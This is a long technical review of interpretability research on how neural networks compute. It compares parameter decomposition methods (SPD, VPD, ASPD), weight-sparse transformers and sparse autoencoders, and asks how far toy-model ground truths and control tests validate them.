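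Other active inputs add noise, but much of it cancels. Suppose input 3 is also 1. If input 2 is 0, groups A and B1 have the same average activation, because they differ only in their weights for input 2. The same holds for B2 and C, so the output is still zero on average. If inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, three quarters of the neurons in group A rise to 0.35 and the rest fall to zero. The group's average is then 0.2625, which gives an output of 1.05. The remaining error comes from averaging over a limited number of neurons in each group.

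Newgas argues that the network learns the dense circuit rather than a sparse one because the dense circuit averages over many neurons, and because training penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation out. The network learned the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own. An approximate calculation gives the dense circuit less noise than the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are active and the layer is wide. That comparison applies to very large networks. In a network the size of Newgas's, the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so the construction would hardly be sparse.

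Training the first layer may also matter less than it seems to. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar. The toy network trained on the fourth power of the error learned sparse codewords, so not all toy networks become dense.

### What would a sparse method report?

A method that kept only the strongest connections would get Newgas's circuit wrong. Of the 1,000 neurons, about 562 are in group A, 188 in each B group and 62 in group C. If the readout spreads its weight evenly within each group, every A neuron has a weight of 4/562 ≈ 0.007, every B neuron has −0.021 and every C neuron has 0.064. The 62 strongest connections are therefore all from group C. Alone, they output 0.2 when both inputs are 0 and 0 otherwise, so the method would produce a circuit that detects the absence of both inputs.

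Removing neurons one at a time would also mislead. When both inputs are 1, each A neuron supplies only about 0.002 of the output, so each would seem unimportant even though the group supplies all of it. If a method instead searched for the smallest set of neurons that keeps the error below some limit, many different sets would do about equally well, and none would be the circuit.

A Jacobian sparse autoencoder might do better because its features describe the layer's inputs and outputs rather than its neurons. Suppose its features were the 100 inputs and the 4,950 ANDs. If only inputs 1 and 2 are 1, the only active output, apart from noise, is their AND, which has a slope of 0.4 with respect to each input. The method would correctly connect this output to those two inputs. It would not show how 1,000 shared neurons compute the result, and the slope would underestimate the effect of switching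 an input off, which lowers the output by 1. The connections between features can therefore be sparse even when the underlying computation is dense.

### Training transformers with few connections

Another approach is to build sparse connections into the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

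They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they fixed as many parts of the network as possible at their average activations while keeping the error low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on the training data.

In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections with the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

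Such models provide a partial ground truth. A zero weight is not a connection, so anyone can check a claim that one part of the network directly affects another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. But nobody chose the algorithms in advance, so Gao and colleagues had to work them out after training, which took about a day per circuit for the three they studied closely.

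They found that keeping only a circuit preserved performance on its task, while removing it from the full network severely damaged performance. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They also predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the full network did make these mistakes. This is better evidence than the removal tests, because the prediction concerned inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

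Some extracted circuits are less reliable. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main results with natural-language tasks, such as choosing the pronoun that matches a name. Parts of the extracted circuits did different jobs than in the full model. The circuits also behaved very differently from the model on inputs slightly unlike those used to find them. Using such a circuit as the answer key for another method could therefore penalise a correct description of the model.

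## How does parameter decomposition perform on transformers and language models?

The toy networks that APD and SPD decomposed have no attention layers, so they handle each input on its own. In a transformer, the same weights may matter at one position and not at another, depending on the surrounding words. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first decomposed a small transformer trained on a task with a well-understood mechanism, then tried the method on GPT-2 small.

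### Induction in a two-layer transformer

The task is a simple form of induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in a text. Each sequence has 64 tokens, and a special token s appears at a random place and again at the end. The transformer has to predict the token that followed s the first time. For example, the answer for "4 9 s 7 2 s" is 7.

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, and copies values from the positions whose keys match best. Three weight matrices compute the queries, keys and values.

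In the example, the expected mechanism takes two steps. In the first layer, the 7 attends to the s before it and picks up the information that it follows an s. In the second layer, that information lets the final s attend to the 7 and copy it. Christensen and Smith argue that a transformer can't solve the task any other way. The training loss also changed abruptly, as they expected.

They had to change SPD's causal importance networks, which originally received the activations at only one position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", such a network might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same score, although the second probably matters more for what follows. The new version includes a small attention step, so the score can depend on the rest of the text.

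| Matrix | Subcomponents in use | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 1 | Token after the first s |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | First s, and about 18% of unrelated tokens |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | First s |
| Layer 2 query | 1 | Final s |
| Layer 2 key | 1 | Token after the first s |
| Layer 2 value | 11 | Token after the first s, about five at a time |

Apart from the stray activity of the first key, this is the expected circuit. SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so the low numbers don't come from a lack of capacity. Christensen and Smith think the last matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

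They also found that the first step picks out the right token because the key matrix makes each position's key match the query of the next position. When they removed the position information from the query, the attention from the 7 to the s before it fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The decomposed model matches the original less closely inside the network than at its output. Second-layer attention was almost identical in the two models, but first-layer attention differed noticeably. This difference is probably harmless, since most first-layer attention has no effect on the answer and the researchers scored only the final token. They acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

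### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". A language model uses little of its capacity on so little text, so training can write a new mechanism into the unused weights and then mark everything else as unimportant. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could output "golf" directly. Christensen and Smith often saw this happen. To counter it, they replaced only a random selection of the decomposed layers at each step, so that a new mechanism couldn't depend on the other layers being replaced too.

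The result had 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction from the whole model. In the first MLP layer, one subcomponent was active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), another only on "Bryant" and a third only on "Woods". Removing their directions from GPT-2's own weights greatly lowered the probability of the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they removed both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the step from the athlete to the sport.

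This is good evidence that the directions matter for these facts. The experiment can't show what else the same weights do, because the decomposition covered only two sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it also did not test the decomposition under the most damaging ablations. They describe the experiment as covering a single layer, although Christensen and Smith's procedure refers to several.

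### Masks that do the most damage

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, extends SPD to a whole language model. It mainly changes the masks. SPD shrinks unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, which rarely produce the worst combination.

Random masks can miss errors when subcomponents cancel each other. Suppose subcomponent A adds 0.1 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 0.1, so removing both is harmless but removing only one is not. If a decomposition has 100 such pairs and wrongly marks them all as unimportant, random masks typically change the output by only about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel. A mask that keeps every A and removes every B changes it by 10.

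VPD searches for masks like this one by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them within the range that the importances allow to increase the difference between the two models' outputs. The training loss gives equal weight to these adversarial masks and to random ones. A fresh search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD keeps one set of adversarial masks throughout training and updates it three times per batch. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposed model without the adversarial loss, they could find masks that made its predictions worse than random.

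VPD also adds a remainder to each matrix's subcomponents so that they sum exactly to the original weights. The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore fixes its importance at zero, includes it in the masking, and penalises its size.

The third change is the penalty on frequently used subcomponents, which discourages VPD from merging unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues chose its logarithmic form mostly by trial and error, but they also justify it by considering how precisely each subcomponent must be stored. Rounding errors do damage every time a subcomponent is used, so subcomponents used more often need more precision, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

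A single large transformer now predicts all the importances, using activations from every layer. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, while the weights it scores number about 28 million. The method therefore needs a large network to select the mechanisms, even though the list of them may be short.

### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text and code, then used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embedding matrices, which hold the rest of the parameters. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972. On average, 205 were active at each position in a text, nearly half of them in the last layer.

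VPD used fewer subcomponents than the 24 matrices' maximum combined rank of 18,432. In the compressed computation model, by contrast, SPD found 100 subcomponents in an input matrix of rank 50. The language model's weights may contain fewer mechanisms relative to their rank, or VPD may have missed many rare mechanisms.

The model's loss shows that VPD missed something. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The table compares several ways of running the decomposed model without the remainder.

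| What remains of each subcomponent | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
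| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the fraction of its training run that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps. The percentages fall steeply because loss improves quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 reduces the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

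The loss is 0.10 higher when all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are removed than when they are present at random strengths, so together they still contribute to the model's performance.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing nearly the whole model. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the percentage also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

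### How much robustness is enough?

To evaluate the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues searched from scratch for damaging masks and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
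| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition therefore withstands a short search, but a 160-step search finds masks that ruin the model's predictions while affecting only supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, many inactive circuits each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove every circuit whose interference is negative and keep the rest, so the interference adds up and changes the output. The inactive circuits would then all have to count as important, although the network barely uses them. The evaluation makes this attack harder by applying the same masks to every text in a batch, so the adversary has to find flaws that affect many inputs at once.

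They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest making a decomposition robust enough that the ablations researchers are likely to perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, are unlikely to hit one of the bad combinations. They also think much greater robustness is achievable.

This is reasonable advice for editing a model, but the divergence of 25 is still hard to interpret because it could come from either harmless interference or incorrectly identified mechanisms. Running the same search on a toy network's true mechanisms could help separate the two by showing how much divergence interference causes by itself.

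### Feature splitting and agreement between runs

The hidden-identity test suggested that SPD doesn't split a mechanism when it has spare subcomponents, and VPD seems to behave the same way on the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. About 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were in use each time, by a slightly different count, and sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

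A second test compared the output directions found at different sizes. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests splitting. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest runs. The VPD figure is weaker evidence than the stable count, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run.

The next table shows how similar the results are across runs with different random starting points. For each item in one run, the researchers found the most similar item in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

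| What they compared | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |

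The runs share some structure, since untrained subcomponents score lower, at 0.13 on each direction and 0.01 as whole matrices. But they agree far less than runs on the toy model of superposition, where SPD found the same columns from different starting points.

Some disagreement between runs is normal, because a mechanism of rank higher than one, like the hidden identity matrix, can be split into rank-one pieces in more than one way. Grouping the pieces should bring the runs back into agreement, but the grouped components score only 0.32. The score may be low because Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune the grouping carefully. They also suggest that a network may have a space of faithful decompositions. In that case, a language model would have no single list of mechanisms to recover, and a method could give different results on different runs without being wrong.

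### Transcoders trained for the same goal

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders or VPD's active subcomponents. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP output, or active parameters. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately.

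Retraining the transcoders on the final output eliminated the advantage. This retraining required choosing whether each transcoder's input came from the original model or from a model whose earlier layers had already been replaced, which lets errors build up. A faithful replacement should work about equally well with either input.

| Method and training input | Rise in loss, same test | Rise in loss, different test |
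|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, activations with accumulated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders often did better than VPD in the setting they were trained for, but much worse outside it. Those trained with accumulated errors had learned to correct for the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original layers do not do.

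Bushnaq and colleagues give two possible explanations for VPD's stability. The first is that its subcomponents are parts of the original weights and keep the original nonlinearities. The second is that its training replaces random selections of matrices, which creates conditions like those in every test. The comparison did not include a transcoder trained on a mixture of the three settings, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

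VPD's subcomponents were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. To measure this, researchers gave another language model several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD did well only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. These low importances seem to be mostly noise, since ignoring them raised the decomposed model's loss by only 0.01.

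### Attention spread over several heads

The toy induction transformer had one head per layer, so it couldn't show whether the method finds computations that several heads share. The language model has six heads per layer. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but a subcomponent of a query or key matrix covers every head in its layer.

In the second layer, one head mostly attends to the previous token, and several others do so less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each active on more than 96% of tokens. The two interact strongly when their positions are close, and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect.

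The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, which make up about 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. A model needs this sort of information to close a bracket or continue a list.

A third example shows that a subcomponent can have a high activation without being important. One query subcomponent has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". Its effect depends on a matching key earlier in the text, which two key subcomponents provide. The match is rather crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

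The ablations show that these subcomponents affect several heads, but not that each is a single mechanism. If two heads had separate mechanisms that read the same direction and were always active, the sum of those mechanisms would be a rank-one matrix, and VPD's training objective would favor merging them. The penalty on frequent use separates mechanisms only if they are active at different times. Researchers could use a toy network with several heads and known mechanisms to check how often VPD merges separate mechanisms.

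### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the subcomponents behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept only the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once without.

| | Without adversarial masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
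| Probability of "her" with only these active | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability with the rest at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability with the rest at damaging strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". A researcher who checked only that they reproduce the answer would conclude that they are the whole mechanism.

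But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out computations that favour other words. The larger set contains much more of what the model does, but damaging masks still lower its probability for "her" below the full model's.

A second prompt, "<u, v", shows how misleading the simpler test can be. The full model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing the relevant second-layer attention outputs cuts this to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the extracted circuit, with only its important subcomponents active, leaves the probability at almost 1. The circuit can therefore reproduce the answer without outputs that the full model depends on.

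Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. They also recognise that their own graphs are incomplete. The graphs estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular prompt, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could run the computation from the graph alone.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of a model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

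The edit kept the subcomponent's reading direction and changed its writing direction. The subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the new writing direction had to be the opposite of the one that raises the score of "o". For example, with a reading of −2 and a strength of 3, the edit adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

The edit worked, but ordinary training with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix, worked better when it had enough examples. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the edit in the surrounding text but more in the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, it caused less in both.

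The researchers chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, and they call the example cherry-picked for that reason. The setup also favoured the subcomponent, because the LoRA examples and the measurements of success both used the tokens on which it was important. An emoticon that it missed would not have counted against the edit. Still, the edit gave a mechanism a new function, which no edit in the toy tests had done, and the result matched what was predicted from the subcomponent's description.

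### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) presents a later method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which scales to larger models by dropping some of VPD's requirements. ASPD trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and links each feature to one rank-one subcomponent of a weight matrix, which is active whenever the feature is. The features must reconstruct the activations, and the active subcomponents must reconstruct the matrix's output.

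They argue that VPD has trouble with deep models because its training signal comes only from the final output and must pass back through all the later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues avoided training on activations inside the network because reconstructing them perfectly would mean reproducing interference that doesn't affect the output.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix from each of three models, including one with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often a language model picked the odd one out of five texts. Random guessing would score 0.20.

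| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD trained on the matrix's output as well | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models, even when importances below 0.1 were ignored. ASPD was also better for targeted edits. On Qwen, removing the subcomponents that ASPD tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

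These results raise doubts about VPD at scale, but they don't show that ASPD finds truer mechanisms. ASPD's subcomponents switch on and off with features trained to be sparse, which gives it an advantage in tests of whether the texts that activate a subcomponent have something in common. VPD is also sensitive to its settings, so another team's run may understate its performance. Most importantly, ASPD doesn't require its subcomponents to add up to the original weights or to withstand ablation in any combination, and those requirements were the main reason to expect parameter decomposition to be more faithful than transcoders. Cao and colleagues dropped both after finding that they had mixed or harmful effects on scores.

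ASPD's best evidence on mechanisms comes from GPT-2 small, where it decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 subcomponents. The point of comparison was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had reverse-engineered in 2022. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", partly by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it. In the circuit's attention heads, ASPD found subcomponents that matched the heads' known roles. Removing one pair of query and key subcomponents largely suppressed attention to the repeated name.

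This is the closest thing to a ground truth currently available for a pretrained language model. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the researchers knew which heads to examine and what to look for. Some subcomponents were also too broad. One responded to any token that follows a name, but the circuit requires a signal specific to the token after John.

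## How much does a result on a toy network say about a language model?

VPD and ASPD could be checked against almost no known mechanisms in language models, so much of the case for parameter decomposition still rests on toy tests. The argument is that a method found a toy network's known mechanisms without being told what they were, so its training objective must favour true mechanisms. It also holds that a language model poses the same problem on a larger scale, so the method should find the true mechanisms there too.

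Each step of this argument can fail. Researchers may have given the method information about the known mechanisms through their choice of settings. The objective may favour the true mechanisms only on the kind of inputs the toy network received. A language model may also be built differently from the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote about their own toy model that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

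### Settings chosen with the answer in view

A toy test is useful if it puts the researcher in the position of someone who doesn't know the mechanisms. APD's tests fell short because its developers searched for values of k that gave the known mechanisms. SPD needed less tuning, but the weight of its importance penalty still varied 300-fold between the toy networks. A stricter test would use some toy networks to fix a rule for choosing the settings, then apply that rule to other networks whose mechanisms the person running the method doesn't know.

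*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how badly a blind choice can turn out with sparse autoencoders. Bal trained a toy model of superposition with 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was active 5% of the time, and the loss weighted some features more than others. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 directions on the network's activations, allowing only k directions to be active at once. A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some direction was at least 0.90.

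| k | Reconstruction loss | Represented features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

A researcher who chose k by reconstruction loss would pick 13, the worst setting for recovery. In practice researchers trade reconstruction against sparsity, but neither measure is enough to identify the k that gives the best recovery. On average only 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 of the represented features are active, so even the best setting allowed more activity than the data contained.

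The percentages are averages over three runs, and the one for k = 13 may be unreliable. When Bal retrained that autoencoder with software settings that make every run identical, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, far outside the spread of the first three runs.

### What could replace the answer key?

When the true mechanisms are unknown, researchers need evidence that would have been different if the decomposition were wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran the standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

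Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative explanations of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues did a simple test of this kind when they compared the agreement between VPD runs with the agreement between untrained subcomponents.

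Such controls have changed how researchers interpret the scores of sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues describe one from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest on a language model's activations. On a test of how well another language model can predict a feature's activity from a description of it, the controls scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, the controls scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. If near-random directions do this well, a high score is little evidence that the learned directions are right.

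Tests with a partial answer key separate the two more clearly. A transformer trained on transcripts of chess games must keep track of the board, and the true position after each move is known. Karvonen and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, used the features of sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the board. The best autoencoder scored 0.85, while those trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01. Linear classifiers trained to read each property of the board directly scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that was in the transformer.

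Even this test needed a control, because many pieces are still on their starting squares and are easy to guess. The autoencoders scored 0.52 at an early layer, where the classifiers found little information about the board. The score fell to 0.01 once the researchers excluded squares where the starting piece was still in place.

Toy data can also test the scores used to evaluate recovery methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* built an "oracle" that output the exact values of 4,096 of the 16,384 true features in a synthetic dataset. Shi and colleagues report that this oracle scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on one popular measure. Changing a method to raise that score could therefore make it less accurate at recovering the true features.

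Another substitute is to predict the effect of an intervention before carrying it out. In May 2026, a preliminary note in the series *Circuits Updates* reported such a test on cross-layer transcoders. The test used ten groups of three to five features that responded to similar texts and promoted similar words but had different effects on a prompt. A language model had to pick the feature in each group that would steer the prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given example texts and 0.381 when also given each feature's connections to later features. Shi and colleagues report that the score was 0.355 with all the available information. The connections provided a little information about the model.

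### When features occur together

In the toy model of superposition and the compressed computation model, each feature has its own input slot and is active independently of the others. Features of text are often related. For example, a passage about a cat is also about an animal, so a "cat" feature would rarely be active without an "animal" feature.

A small calculation shows that this can change which decomposition SPD prefers. Suppose a network writes feature A along direction w_A and feature B along w_B. The expected mechanisms are w_A e_Aᵀ and w_B e_Bᵀ, where e_A and e_B pick out the two inputs. The following pieces add up to exactly the same weights:

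w_A (e_A − e_B)ᵀ and (w_A + w_B) e_Bᵀ

The first reads the difference between the two inputs, and the second writes both features whenever B is present. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the number of pieces needed is:

| Input | Expected mechanisms | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 2 |

When features are independent, B usually occurs without A, and the expected mechanisms need fewer pieces than the alternative. But the alternative needs fewer if B never occurs without A. For example, if A occurs alone on 15% of inputs and with B on another 5%, the expected mechanisms need an average of 0.25 pieces per input and the alternative needs 0.20. The importance penalty would therefore favour the alternative, which is the wrong answer. SPD's random masks can't correct this, because an unneeded piece reads exactly zero from the input and shrinking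 it doesn't change the output.

The example depends on A and B having equal strength when they occur together. If their strengths varied independently, the first piece would no longer be zero. Even so, a method could pass every test on independent features and fail on features arranged in a hierarchy.

Sparse autoencoders do fail in this way. A general feature doesn't activate on inputs where it is plainly present, because a more specific feature has taken over its contribution. Bal says the sparsity objective causes this failure, called absorption, whenever features form a hierarchy, and that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity doesn't resolve it.

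Correlated features also make it harder to choose the sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active features encourages mixtures of correlated ones, while allowing too many produces other bad mixtures. On their hierarchical data, the average cosine similarity between learned directions and their true matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that in the related audit, the setting that gave the best directions did not best predict when features were active.

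How often each feature occurs also affects recovery, even when features are independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, only one design found nearly all the true directions, and only when all features were equally common. When a few features were common and most were rare, as in language, the best design recovered 43% of the directions. Two designs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all for the most frequent features. Parameter decomposition may miss rare mechanisms just as easily, but the toy tests of APD and SPD made every feature equally frequent, so they did not test for this.

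Shi and colleagues describe a proposal that a language model's activations are the sum of sparse features and a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. A method that recovers only rarely active parts would leave the dense component in its error. SPD can represent a dense computation, as it did with a single block of rank 50 in the compressed computation model, but researchers had to recognise that the 50 pieces formed one block.

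### Right direction, no effect

In the main experiment, Bal tested whether a direction that matches a known feature also has the expected effect. For each of the 22 represented features, Bal took the closest direction in the autoencoder and ran 500 inputs with only that feature active. Switching the direction off should lower that feature's output and leave the others unchanged. Bal divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs, so a ratio of 100 means the feature's output changed 100 times as much as the others did on average.

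| Repeatable run | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by cosine similarity | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but never active for the feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median ratio of target to other effects | 134 | 68 |

In Bal's earlier runs, 17 of the 22 closest directions in the autoencoder with k = 13 were never active for their features. Bal's abstract describes this as 77% of the features that had passed the cosine test, but few features in that autoencoder had passed it. The figure from the repeatable run, 3 of 18, is safer to use.

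The two failures at k = 4 occurred because the toy network had stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned only one direction for the pair. Since the autoencoder's activations can't be negative, that direction was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The cosine score ignores signs, so both features counted as recovered, with a similarity of 0.9997 for feature 8. The direction is useless for detecting feature 8, but forcing its activation to a negative value, which the autoencoder never produces by itself, would still steer the network towards that feature.

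A version of this problem arises in parameter decomposition when one subcomponent holds two opposite columns. The APD paper checked the effects of removing components in the compressed computation model. The tests on the toy model of superposition scored only direction and length, and a similar check for every matched column would strengthen them.

Bal also tried the audit on a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. The audit covered 83 concepts. Only 7 had a matching direction, and 1 of those was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

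### Do language models use their neurons as the toys do?

Researchers took up superposition partly to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer because they believed the layer represented more features than it had neurons. They rated how well a person could interpret each neuron on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

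Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread this kind of evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. These percentages depend on the cutoff for counting an activation and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

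In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to detect several different things started by detecting one and then came to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied early examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that left the model's size and training data the same. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars of all kinds, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

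*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospels. Those inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

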